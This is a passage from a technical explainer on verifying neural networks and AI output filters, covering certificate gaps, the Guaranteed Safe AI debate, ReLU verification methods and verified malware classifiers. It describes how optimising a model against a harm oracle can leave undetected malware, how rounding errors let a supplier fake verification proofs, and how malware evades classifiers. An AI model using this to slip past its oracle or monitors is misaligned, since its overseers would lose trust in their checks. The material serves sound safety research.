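The certificate bounds only P(flagged). It gives no information about the other term, because the verifier never works with F itself.

Suppose a model writes a million programs. The oracle flags 100 of them, of which 90 are malware and 10 are false alarms, and it misses another 400 that are malware. A certificate that the probability of a flagged output is at most 0.0001 matches these counts exactly, but 490 of the programs are malware, nearly five times the number expected by a reader who mistakes the certificate for a limit on malware. The inequality bounds the probability of malware at 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005, just above the true rate of 0.00049.

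It is tempting to fill the gap with the oracle's miss rate, the share of malware that it fails to flag. If this share is r, the missing term equals r × P(forbidden), and rearranging the inequality gives

P(forbidden) ≤ P(flagged) / (1 − r).

In the formula, r has to be the oracle's miss rate on the malware this particular model writes. In the example, the oracle missed 400 of 490 malicious programs, or 82%, so r is 0.82 and the formula gives a correct upper bound of about 0.00056. If the oracle had missed only 5% of the malware in a test collection, using that rate would give 0.0001 / 0.95, or about 0.000105, which is far below the true rate. The two miss rates could differ this much because the test collection may have held well-known malware by human programmers. If the oracle misses everything the model writes, r is 1 and there is no bound.

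Experts could estimate the missing term by reading a random sample of the programs that the oracle didn't flag. If they read n programs and none is malicious, they can be 95% confident that the rate of malware among unflagged programs is below about 3/n. To get this bound down to 0.0001, they would have to read about 30,000 programs. The estimate would hold only for the mix of prompts that produced the sample, and an attacker can choose different prompts. The experts would also have to decide how to classify remote-administration programs.

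The gap can widen if a developer trains the model until the oracle stops flagging its outputs. In the example, this could remove the 90 flagged pieces of malware and leave the other 400, or replace the 90 with versions that the oracle misses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses this danger as Goodhart's law. A measurable stand-in for harm may agree well with people's judgement in normal situations but stop agreeing once a system is optimised against it.

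The missing term is guaranteed to be zero only if the oracle flags everything in F. A test that rejects whatever it can't prove harmless does this, provided "harmless" has an exact definition.

### Guaranteed safe AI

People disagree about whether anyone can define the forbidden outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems in critical roles should come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

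The world model is included because harm is an effect of the output rather than a feature of it. A world model could in principle include the facts that separate the support desk from the thief, such as who owns the laptop and what they agreed to, which are unavailable to an oracle that reads only the text.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a rule written in ordinary language, which is roughly what a language-model judge does. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties. A level 7 specification would encode everything that people might want in every context. A definition of malware that covered authorisation and intent would have to be well above level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues are cautious about such definitions. Specifying that a chatbot never gives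 harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, and people would still disagree about borderline cases.

For code, the proposal includes an example that avoids defining malware. A language model translates a program from one programming language to another, and the specification requires the translation to behave the same as the original and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. If the original is trustworthy, a translation that provably does the same thing cannot contain an added malicious function. No program can decide whether any two given programs are equivalent, but the system can refuse every translation without a proof. This works well for translation because the original program serves as the specification. Someone who asks for a new program to sort their photographs has no such original, and would have to write down exactly what the program may and may not do.

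The best-known written objections are Andrew Dickson's. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, quotes and answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson argues that the proofs would apply only to a simplified model of the world, and that nobody has the detailed data needed to make such a model accurate. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed.

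This objection is weaker for malware than for a Mars landing, at least when it concerns the program's own behaviour. A program is a mathematical object, so someone can prove that it never writes outside a certain folder, assuming that the compiler and the computer work correctly. Thompson's compiler shows that this assumption matters. The objection applies fully to whether the program will harm anyone, since that depends on the people who use it.

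Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be precise as long as it is never wrong. A model that only predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is vague, but it is enough to prove that something which melts at 60 will stay solid. For malware, never being wrong means assuming the worst about everything unknown. If the model can't predict who will use a remote-administration program, the user could be a thief, so the system must refuse to write it. The proof would be valid, but the support desk would again not get the program it needs. Ammann accepts a similar loss in an example from biology, where a test that rejects any virus capable of entering human cells would also reject some useful gene therapies.

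Dickson also objects that supporters of the proposal expect proofs of a zero failure rate. Ammann answers that a proof can instead establish a bound, for example that the probability of failure is at most 1%. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't help to define malware. If the specification is only a stand-in for F, bounding the probability of violating it bounds P(flagged), and the other term remains unknown.

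Both sides expect AI to become much better at writing proofs, but they disagree about how much this will help. Dickson thinks the harder work comes earlier, in building the model and writing the specification. Ammann expects AI assistants to help there too, for instance by finding surprising cases that a draft specification gets wrong. For malware, an assistant could show its user a backup tool that the draft forbids or spyware that the draft allows. Someone would still have to decide which programs to forbid, and any such rule would have to treat identical copies of a program the same way.

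Both sides doubt that the approach will work for chatbots. Dickson doubts that anyone will build a chatbot with a proof that it never misinforms. Ammann agrees that the approach isn't promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety seems intractable. She recommends it for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids, and for replacing important software with verified versions. In a comment on her reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for guarantees on today's AI to argue that it is important. His complaint applies to malware too, because a general-purpose model that writes code for anyone who asks is among the systems people most want guarantees for, but it takes its requests in natural language.

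Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, suggests in the same discussion that the specification doesn't need a test for harm. In his example, a safety board lists the DNA sequences that a synthesis machine may make, and the machine provably makes nothing else. A similar list of approved programs would exclude malware, but the model couldn't write anything new. A list of approved operations would let it write new programs, but those could include ransomware, which can be built from operations that are harmless on their own.

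People can still write specifications that forbid particular actions without defining malice, such as "the program never opens a network connection" or "the program never reads stored passwords". A rule against network connections would have kept the package on PyPI from sending anyone's credentials away, but it would also forbid every email program.

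## How a verifier proves the property for a small network

No program can answer every question about programs, but a ReLU network is simpler than a program because it always stops after a fixed number of multiplications, additions and ReLUs. Bollig translates such a network into a logical formula built from linear inequalities, and an algorithm can decide every formula of this kind. So if A and F are also given by linear inequalities, the property is decidable. The remaining question is how long the decision takes.

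In the translation, each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases: either its input z ≤ 0 and its output h = 0, or z > 0 and h = z. Each case is simple, but verification is hard because a network has many ReLUs, and each one can double the number of possible combinations.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
s = h₁ + h₂ − 1.25

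The allowed set A contains every pair (x₁, x₂) with both values between 0 and 1, and the output is forbidden if s is positive. In a toy malware detector, x₁ and x₂ could be two measurements of a malicious file, and s could be the "benign" score minus the "malicious" score.

Many verifiers begin by looking for a counterexample, because a single one disproves the property. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from some input in A, calculates which small change would raise s fastest, makes that change, and moves back into A if the step has left it. After many steps on this network, the search reaches s = −0.25, for example at the input (1, 0), and gets no higher. This suggests that the property is true but doesn't prove it, because the search tests only some of the inputs in A.

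### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network in place of a single number. With both inputs between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₁ + x₂ − 1. Each ReLU turns the range from −1 to 1 into the range from 0 to 1. The output is therefore at most

1 + 1 − 1.25 = 0.75.

This bound is correct, but it leaves room for positive values, so the verdict is "unknown".

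The bound is loose because h₁ equals 1 only when x₂ is 0, and h₂ equals 1 only when x₂ is 1. No input makes both equal 1, but the calculation adds the two maxima. In a deeper network the error grows, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. The method's advantage is that it needs only two numbers per unit, so it takes little more computation than running the network twice.

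### Linear relaxation

A tighter method records how each unit depends on the inputs. A ReLU's graph has a bend at zero, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), which gives

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The graph is flat from l to 0 and then rises to u, so it never goes above this line. Also, h is at least 0 and at least z.

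In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, and the upper line becomes (z + 1)/2. Substituting the inputs gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2
h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2.

When the verifier adds these, x₂ cancels, and s is at most x₁ − 0.75. Since x₁ is at most 1, s is at most 0.25. This bound is much tighter than 0.75, but the property is still undecided.

The rest of the error comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU, which is widest at z = 0. There the unit outputs 0, while the line's value is −lu/(u − l), or 0.5 in this case. At the input (1, 0), the second unit receives 0, so using the line in place of the ReLU raises the bound by 0.5, to 0.25, when the true output is −0.25.

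For a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. When a unit has a negative weight, the verifier uses the lower line, h ≥ αz, where α can be any value between 0 and 1. The best α differs from unit to unit. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, tunes these values by gradient ascent, much as training tunes weights.

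If l is at least 0, the unit always copies its input, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases the verifier can use the exact value. Only units whose input may have either sign, here called undecided ReLUs, introduce error.

### Branch and bound

To remove the error, the verifier can split the problem on the sign of an undecided ReLU's input and bound each case separately. It first splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, then h₁ is 0, and the upper line for h₂ gives a low enough bound. If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, then h₁ equals x₁ − x₂, but the bound using the upper line for h₂ is still 0.25, so the verifier splits this case again on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1.

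| Case | Bound on s | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1.25 | −0.25 |
| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0 | x₁ − x₂ − 1.25 | −0.25 |
| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≥ 0 | 2x₁ − 2.25 | −0.25 |

Every input in A falls under one of these rows, so s is never positive and the property is proved. Two signs allow four combinations, but three cases were enough because one bound covered two combinations. Branch and bound saves most of its time by settling large parts of the problem like this, without splitting them fully.

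A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x₂ into four equal parts, interval bounds alone show that s is at most 0 in each part, which is just enough to prove the property. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but not for a photograph with 3,072 pixel values, since halving the range of each value would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, another leading tool, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

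Results from a tool called SuperSimple give an idea of how much splitting adds. Its developer deliberately left splitting out, so it searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation once. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that the best tools proved.

*Reluplex* does the same kind of search differently, by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that Reluplex always keeps a value for every variable, even when some values contradict each other. It first repairs the linear equations and then one faulty ReLU at a time, which may break an equation again. If it removes all the contradictions, it has found a counterexample. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs don't work, so it may never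 have to split most of them. The paper treats this as a form of branch and bound, in which the linear part of the problem provides the bound.

### Why the exact problem is hard

With n undecided ReLUs, there can be 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Tools finish in seconds because many units are decided from the start, splitting on one unit often decides others, and good bounds settle most cases early.

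Undecided ReLUs can make a problem harder even when the network's function doesn't change. Suppose z always lies between 2 and 4, so that ReLU(z) is simply z. The expression

ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3

also equals z, but it contains two undecided ReLUs. Relusplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, rewrites networks on this principle, and the competition includes a benchmark made with it. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, while PyRAT settled 94.

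No known method avoids the exponential growth in every case. *Reluplex* is usually cited for the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a method that always found solutions quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

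Here the proposed solution is a counterexample, an allowed input that produces a forbidden output, and checking it means running the network on that input. This is quick only if the counterexample doesn't need an enormous number of digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves a limit on how many digits are needed, which an earlier argument had left out.

The other half of the proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then

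ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

is 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding one such unit per clause gives a total of 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. The network's inputs could also be fractions, so each variable needs the additional term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let an output be forbidden when both totals are 0. A counterexample is then a solution of the formula, and a fast verifier would be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

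The difficulty doesn't require a deep network, since this one has only one layer of ReLUs. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves NP-hardness for one-layer networks with simple specifications and for networks whose weights meet only minimal requirements.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so particular instances can still be easy. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all of them, with about 100 seconds per network.

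### Certified training

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Certified training rewards correct answers on examples, as ordinary training does, but it also runs a verifier, measures how far the verifier's bound is from proving the property, and adjusts the weights to improve that bound.

In the example, the interval bound of 0.75 was too loose. If training reduced the weights on h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 0.6, the bound would fall to 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.25 = −0.05, and interval bounds would prove the property without splitting. But the network's outputs would also change, for example from −0.25 to −0.65 at the input (1, 0). In a classifier, changes like this can make the answers worse.

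Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, describe a dilemma in choosing the verifier for training. A loose verifier restricts the network more than the property requires, which lowers its accuracy, while a precise one complicates the optimisation so much that training can produce a poor network. Either kind has to run at every training step, which takes a lot of computation.

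Certified training lowered the accuracy of the classifiers of small photographs mentioned earlier. They were trained on a collection called CIFAR-10, and ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of its test images correctly. The network for changes of up to 8/255 has a standard accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy (the share of images with a proof) of 35.49%. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 1.34% of the images, so for about 20% of all test images, the network classifies the original photograph correctly but misclassifies some slightly altered version.

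For the smaller radius of 2/255, the limits of the verifier matter more. A wider version of the network raised standard accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37%, but certified accuracy fell from 66.04% to 60.28%. The share of images on which α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds also rose, from 6.58% to 14.33%. If all the undecided images are robust, the true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62% for the narrower network and 74.61% for the wider one, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

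### The leading tools in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. The best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks in the main track receives 100 points and the others receive a proportion of that, so the maximum score is 2,400. The table shows the six highest scores, how many of the 3,373 instances each of those tools settled correctly, and how many of its results the organisers penalised as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

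| Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN also won the smaller extended track, with 600 points against 574 for Vibecheck and 478 for PyRAT.

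Vibecheck is a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They describe it as "vibe-coded". It came within 3% of the winner's score and had no penalised results. That is a good record, but a good record can't prove that a tool's code is free of errors, whether it was written by hand or with an AI.

### Rounding errors

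The calculations for the example used exact numbers, but computers round. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format has too few digits to store 100,000,001. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Two machines can therefore compute different outputs for the same network and input if they add the same terms in different orders.

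*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the full-precision network is therefore the wrong target for a verifier.

The errors are usually tiny, but an attacker can look for cases where they make the verifier's result wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched efficiently for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claims that a pretrained network was robust. They also constructed networks whose weights cause an incomplete verifier to return wrong results. A dishonest supplier could construct a malware detector this way to obtain a "proof" that it works when it doesn't.

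Jia and Rinard recommend modeling the rounding either exactly or conservatively. A conservative verifier rounds every upper limit up and every lower limit down, so the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers say it remains sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another option is to verify the code that runs the network, with its actual number formats. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies this approach and notes that general software verifiers don't scale well to large networks. Practitioners have therefore had to use infinite-precision models or testing instead.

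Rounding is also the reason the competition's new rule for counterexamples allows no tolerance on the inputs. Suppose the constant in the example were 1 instead of 1.25. The largest possible value of s would be exactly 0, so the property would still be true. But if x₁ could exceed its limit by 0.0001, the input (1.0001, 0) would give s = 0.0002, which is forbidden. Under the old rule, one tool could have proved the property while another refuted it with this input, and the organisers might have had to accept both answers. They now run every reported input with a fixed version of the same software. This makes their decisions repeatable, although another program could still give a different result in a borderline case.

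### Wrong answers and hidden counterexamples

The number of penalised results is an imperfect measure of soundness. Agate's 955 penalised results include invalid counterexamples caused by a last-minute bug, according to its developer. Invalid counterexamples are easy to detect, but the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the right answer.

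SobolBox shows that many unproved verdicts can go unnoticed. It samples many inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports "proved" if these stay outside F. Its developer states openly that such verdicts are unsound, since the worst input may lie between the samples. The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs and penalised only two of its results. The credited verdicts may all be correct, but sampling did not prove them.

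ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark with small image transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators removed the instances for which they found a counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for these networks or a bug, and the score doesn't show which.

Benchmarks with known answers are a stricter test. Half of the formulas in the SAT ReLU benchmark have a solution, and the benchmark's creator knew which ones. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalised results and CORA's only one came from this benchmark.

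SoundnessBench, with its planted counterexamples, is harder. Out of 60 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 14 and refuted 45, and the remaining one was its only penalised result in the main track. Vibecheck also proved 14 and refuted 39, without a penalty. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. CORA proved 14, refuted none and left the rest unknown, which is the right behaviour for a sound tool that can't find the planted counterexamples.

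### Proofs that a program can check

A verifier could instead output a proof for a separate program to check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are large programs tuned for speed and are usually too hard to prove correct, while a program that only checks proofs can be small and simple.

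According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), such a proof is a tree that copies the verifier's case splits. At the end of each branch stands a list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, which shows that no counterexample exists in that case. The example has three such ends. Take the one in which both ReLU inputs are at least 0. A counterexample there would have to satisfy

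2x₁ − 2.25 > 0,

while membership in A requires x₁ ≤ 1. Multiplying the second inequality by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts 2x₁ > 2.25. The multipliers are 1 for the first inequality and 2 for the second. Finding them may take a long search in a large network, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the branches cover every case and that each bound on a ReLU follows from a valid rule.

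The verifier Marabou can produce proofs of this kind and includes a program that checks them. An error in that program could cause it to accept a wrong proof, so researchers have written another checker in a language that also let them prove the checker correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls the new checker the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

Proof size is a practical obstacle, because a search with millions of cases produces a proof with millions of branches. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a smaller network instead. The complete proof then has two parts, one showing that the smaller network has the property and one showing that its possible outputs include all those of the original. Any verifier can do the initial search, even one that doesn't produce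 proofs, because proof production starts only after the verifier returns "proved".

Farkas vectors also rely on exact arithmetic. A checked proof can rule out a bug in the verifier's search, but it doesn't account for rounding errors in the program that runs the network unless the inequalities include a margin for them.

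## Verified malware classifiers and what their proofs cover

For a malware classifier, the forbidden output is a wrong label. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Benchmark*, presented malware classification as a test problem for verifiers. In a fuller study, *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) trained six small networks and tried to prove that each was locally robust around files with known labels. Three took a list of measurements from a file as input, and the other three took the file as an image.

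### Files as lists of measurements

The measurements come from BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files. BODMAS describes each file with 2,381 numbers, called features, such as its size, the number of libraries it uses and how random its bytes look. One of the three networks has no hidden layer, so it only computes weighted sums. The other two each have one hidden layer, with 4 ReLU units in one network and 16 in the other. All three classify about 99% of test files correctly.

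Features have very different ranges, so Robinette and colleagues set the allowed change as a percentage of each feature's range. They ran two verifiers, NNV and nnenum, on 100 test files. The table gives the percentage of files for which nnenum proved that the classifier gives the correct label under every allowed change.

| Features that may change | Allowed change | No hidden layer | 4 units | 16 units |
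|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,381 | 0.01% | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| All 2,381 | 0.05% | 61 | 73 | 71 |
| All 2,381 | 0.1% | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.01% | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.05% | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.1% | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Discrete only | 0.1% | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Discrete only | 0.5% | 90 | 98 | 99 |
| Discrete only | 1% | 68 | 90 | 92 |
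| Continuous only | 1% | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Continuous only | 5% | 84 | 97 | 96 |
| Continuous only | 10% | 56 | 81 | 82 |

NNV's results were the same or up to seven points lower. Both tools averaged about a second or less per file on an ordinary computer.

NNV looks for counterexamples among 500 random points in A before it attempts a proof. Finding none would be weak evidence that none exist. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report from a security research project, mentions that researchers still found harmful changes in networks rated more than 99.999% likely to be locally robust. If 0.001% of the inputs in A led to forbidden outputs, 500 random points would have about a 0.5% chance of including one.

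The high percentages in the middle of the table come from proofs that cover changes only to the 39 discrete or continuous features and hold the other 2,342 fixed. Also, more than half of the 100 files are benign. A proof about a benign file guarantees that a small change won't cause a false alarm, but it doesn't show that the detector catches malware.

### Files as pictures

The other three networks use Malimg, a collection of 9,339 pictures of malware from 25 families. A family is a group of malicious programs that share important characteristics and often the same original code. Each byte of a file becomes one grey pixel in its picture, with 0 as black and 255 as white. Files from the same family tend to produce similar patterns.

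Robinette and colleagues shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and trained networks to identify its malware family. One network was linear, and the others first passed the picture through a layer of 4 or 16 small filters. They then took five pictures from each family and let every pixel change by up to 1, 2 or 3 steps on the 255-step scale.

| Network | Tool | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Average time, 3 steps |
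|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | NNV | 85% | 83% | 79% | 0.85 s |
| Linear | nnenum | 90% | 86% | 82% | 3.69 s |
| 4 filters | NNV | 89% | 76% | 62% | 82 s |
| 4 filters | nnenum | 94% | 80% | 66% | 11 s |
| 16 filters | NNV | 88% | 82% | 67% | 710 s |
| 16 filters | nnenum | 90% | 86% | 64% | 43 s |

Some proofs are missing because the tools timed out on the larger networks. The two tools also disagree about the linear network, and loose ReLU bounds can't explain that disagreement because the network has no ReLUs.

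The averages hide large differences between families. With changes of up to 2 steps, NNV verified all five pictures of Skintrim.N on every network, but none of Autorun.K or Swizzor.gen!I on any network. Scarce training data doesn't explain this, since Skintrim.N had only 55 training pictures, fewer than either of the other two. The linear network's 83% average therefore provides no guarantee against Autorun.K.

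In these experiments, the forbidden output is the wrong malware family. Every picture in Malimg shows malware and "benign" isn't one of the 25 classes, so a counterexample only means that the network confuses one kind of malware with another. That could mislead an analyst deciding how to respond to an attack, but it wouldn't cause the file to be labeled safe.

### MalBeWare

The annual verification competition now includes a malware classification benchmark called MalBeWare. Its three networks have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs each. Each of the 50 specifications applies to all three networks, which makes 150 instances. The time limit averages about 100 seconds per instance. In 2026, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 150, proving 121 and refuting 29.

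It is hard to find out what those 121 proofs establish. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list MalBeWare as a malware classification benchmark but don't describe it. They note that they had not yet received descriptions of some benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues repeat the note a year later.

The sizes of the networks provide a strong clue. A linear network from 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels to 25 families has 4,096 × 25 weights and 25 constants, or 102,425 parameters, which matches the smallest MalBeWare network. If the 16 filters in the largest Malimg network are each three pixels wide and high and stay inside the picture, they produce 62 × 62 × 16 = 61,504 numbers. Connecting these to 25 families takes about 1.54 million parameters, which matches the largest. SoS-VO (2025), slides from a project that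 Robinette had worked on, also lists adding a malware benchmark to the competition among the project's activities.

The property is very probably that, given a picture of malware from family y, the network assigns to family y every picture whose pixels are all within a set distance of the corresponding pixels in the original. The published descriptions don't give the distance. If this reading is right, the 121 proofs concern which malware family the network assigns, and none of them shows that a detector never labels malware as benign.

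The competition result still shows progress in verification speed. In the 2024 study, NNV needed almost 12 minutes on average for the largest network with changes of 3 steps. Two years later, a tool could settle every instance for networks of the same size in under two minutes each. Other detectors may soon be available for testing, since GREIA's *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (2026) comes with a detector and property files for verifiers.

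### Small numbers and working programs

A malware author wants a file that still does its harmful work but that the classifier mislabels, however much its pixels or features change. A verifier covers every input within a set numerical distance of the original, including inputs that couldn't be working programs.

Suppose first that each pixel represents exactly one byte. On common PC processors, byte 116 can begin an instruction that jumps to another part of the program if two values are equal, and byte 117 can begin one that jumps if they are not. Changing one pixel by one step can therefore reverse a password check. If every pixel may change by up to one step in either direction, there are about 3⁴⁰⁹⁶, or 10¹⁹⁵⁴, possible pictures, almost all of which would encode broken programs.

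Now suppose the program's author adds one harmless byte near the start. The program can be built to work as before, but every later byte shifts by one position. If four neighbouring bytes were 10, 200, 30 and 180, the same four pixels might now show 0, 10, 200 and 30. Those pixels have changed by 10, 190, 170 and 150 steps, while the largest change in the study was 3.

Because the picture is shrunk, A does contain some altered programs that still run. A 409,600-byte file has 100 bytes for every pixel in a 64-by-64 picture. If shrinking averages those bytes, an attacker can change one byte in each hundred by up to 100 steps and move the pixel by only one. Some of those bytes may be text or unused space, where a change need not stop the program from running. If shrinking instead keeps one byte in each hundred and ignores the rest, the attacker can change the ignored bytes without affecting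 the picture. But adding a long block of zeros to the end of the file would squeeze the original program into the upper part of the picture and leave the lower part black, putting the picture far outside A.

Tănăsescu (2026), in *Robustness of CNN-based malware byteplot classification under standard image transformations*, tests classifiers of this kind under changes normally used on photographs. These changes have a similar problem, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a blurred image of a program would not run if converted back into bytes.

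The feature changes that a verifier checks may not match the changes possible in real files. Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature that ranges from 3 to 567, where a change of 0.1% of the range is about 0.56. If that feature counts libraries, then for a file with 20 libraries the verifier checks impossible values such as 20.3 but leaves out 21. One discrete feature ranges up to 4.3 billion, so the same 0.1% allows it to change by more than 4 million.

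Most of the features (2,091) are hashed. A hash function turns text, such as a name, into a number, and a slightly different text usually gives a completely different number. A tiny change to a hashed feature therefore has no clear meaning. The features also depend on each other. Adding a library to a file raises the library count by one, makes the file longer and changes some of the hashed features by a large amount. The proofs that vary only discrete and continuous features hold the hashed features fixed, so they don't cover the modified file.

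Robinette and colleagues recognise the problem and call for more work on which changes are meaningful. They defend the test on all features because some points in A correspond to meaningful changes. That is true, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks that malware authors actually use fall within A. Someone could measure this the way Casadio and colleagues did for sentences, by making working variants of known malware and counting how many fall within A.

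### Certificates for edited bytes

Distance can also be measured in edits, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a byte. Inserting the harmless byte near the start of the program then counts as one edit, however many pixels it moves. Certificates for this distance come from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Robinette and colleagues mention one version, randomized deletion (RS-Del), among the defences against altered inputs.

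The detector deletes each byte of the file with probability p and uses a network to classify what remains. It repeats this many times and outputs the most common label. Let q be the probability that the network labels the original file "malicious" after these random deletions.

Suppose an attacker replaces k bytes. With probability pᵏ, the random deletion removes all k of them, and the altered file then leaves exactly the same remainder as the original. In all other cases, assume the worst, which is that the network would have answered "malicious" for the original and answers "benign" for the altered file. The new probability q′ of a "malicious" answer then satisfies

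q′ ≥ q − (1 − pᵏ).

The same bound holds for k insertions, k deletions or any mixture of k edits, because the same bytes remain in both files whenever the random deletion removes every byte that the attacker added, removed or replaced. The majority vote can't change as long as the bound is above one half. With p = 0.995 and q = 0.98, the bound stays above one half for up to 130 edits anywhere in the file.

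The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks far too large for branch and bound. But deleting 99.5% of the bytes leaves only about 1,000 of a file's 200,000, and the network has to recognise malware from those scattered bytes. If p is 0.9, the network gets 20 times as many bytes, but the certificate shrinks to six edits. The detector also has to estimate q by sampling. If the network classifies all of 150 randomly shortened copies as malicious, q is at least 0.98 with 95% confidence, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

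De-randomized smoothing avoids the sampling, and DRSM applies it to malware detectors. The detector cuts the file into fixed windows, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. Overwriting bytes in one window can change only that window's vote. If 14 of 20 windows vote "malicious", an attacker can switch three of them and the file is still classified as malicious, by 11 votes to 9. Overwriting a block no longer than one window affects at most two windows, so the certificate covers anything the attacker could write there. It doesn't cover insertions, because an inserted byte shifts later bytes across window boundaries.

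Both certificates match malware authors' methods more closely than a limit on pixel changes does, but authors aren't restricted to small edits. An author can easily add a megabyte of unused data to the end of a program, which counts as more than a million insertions. An author can also pack the program, which means compressing or encrypting it and adding a short routine that restores it when it runs. Packing changes nearly every byte without changing the program's behaviour.

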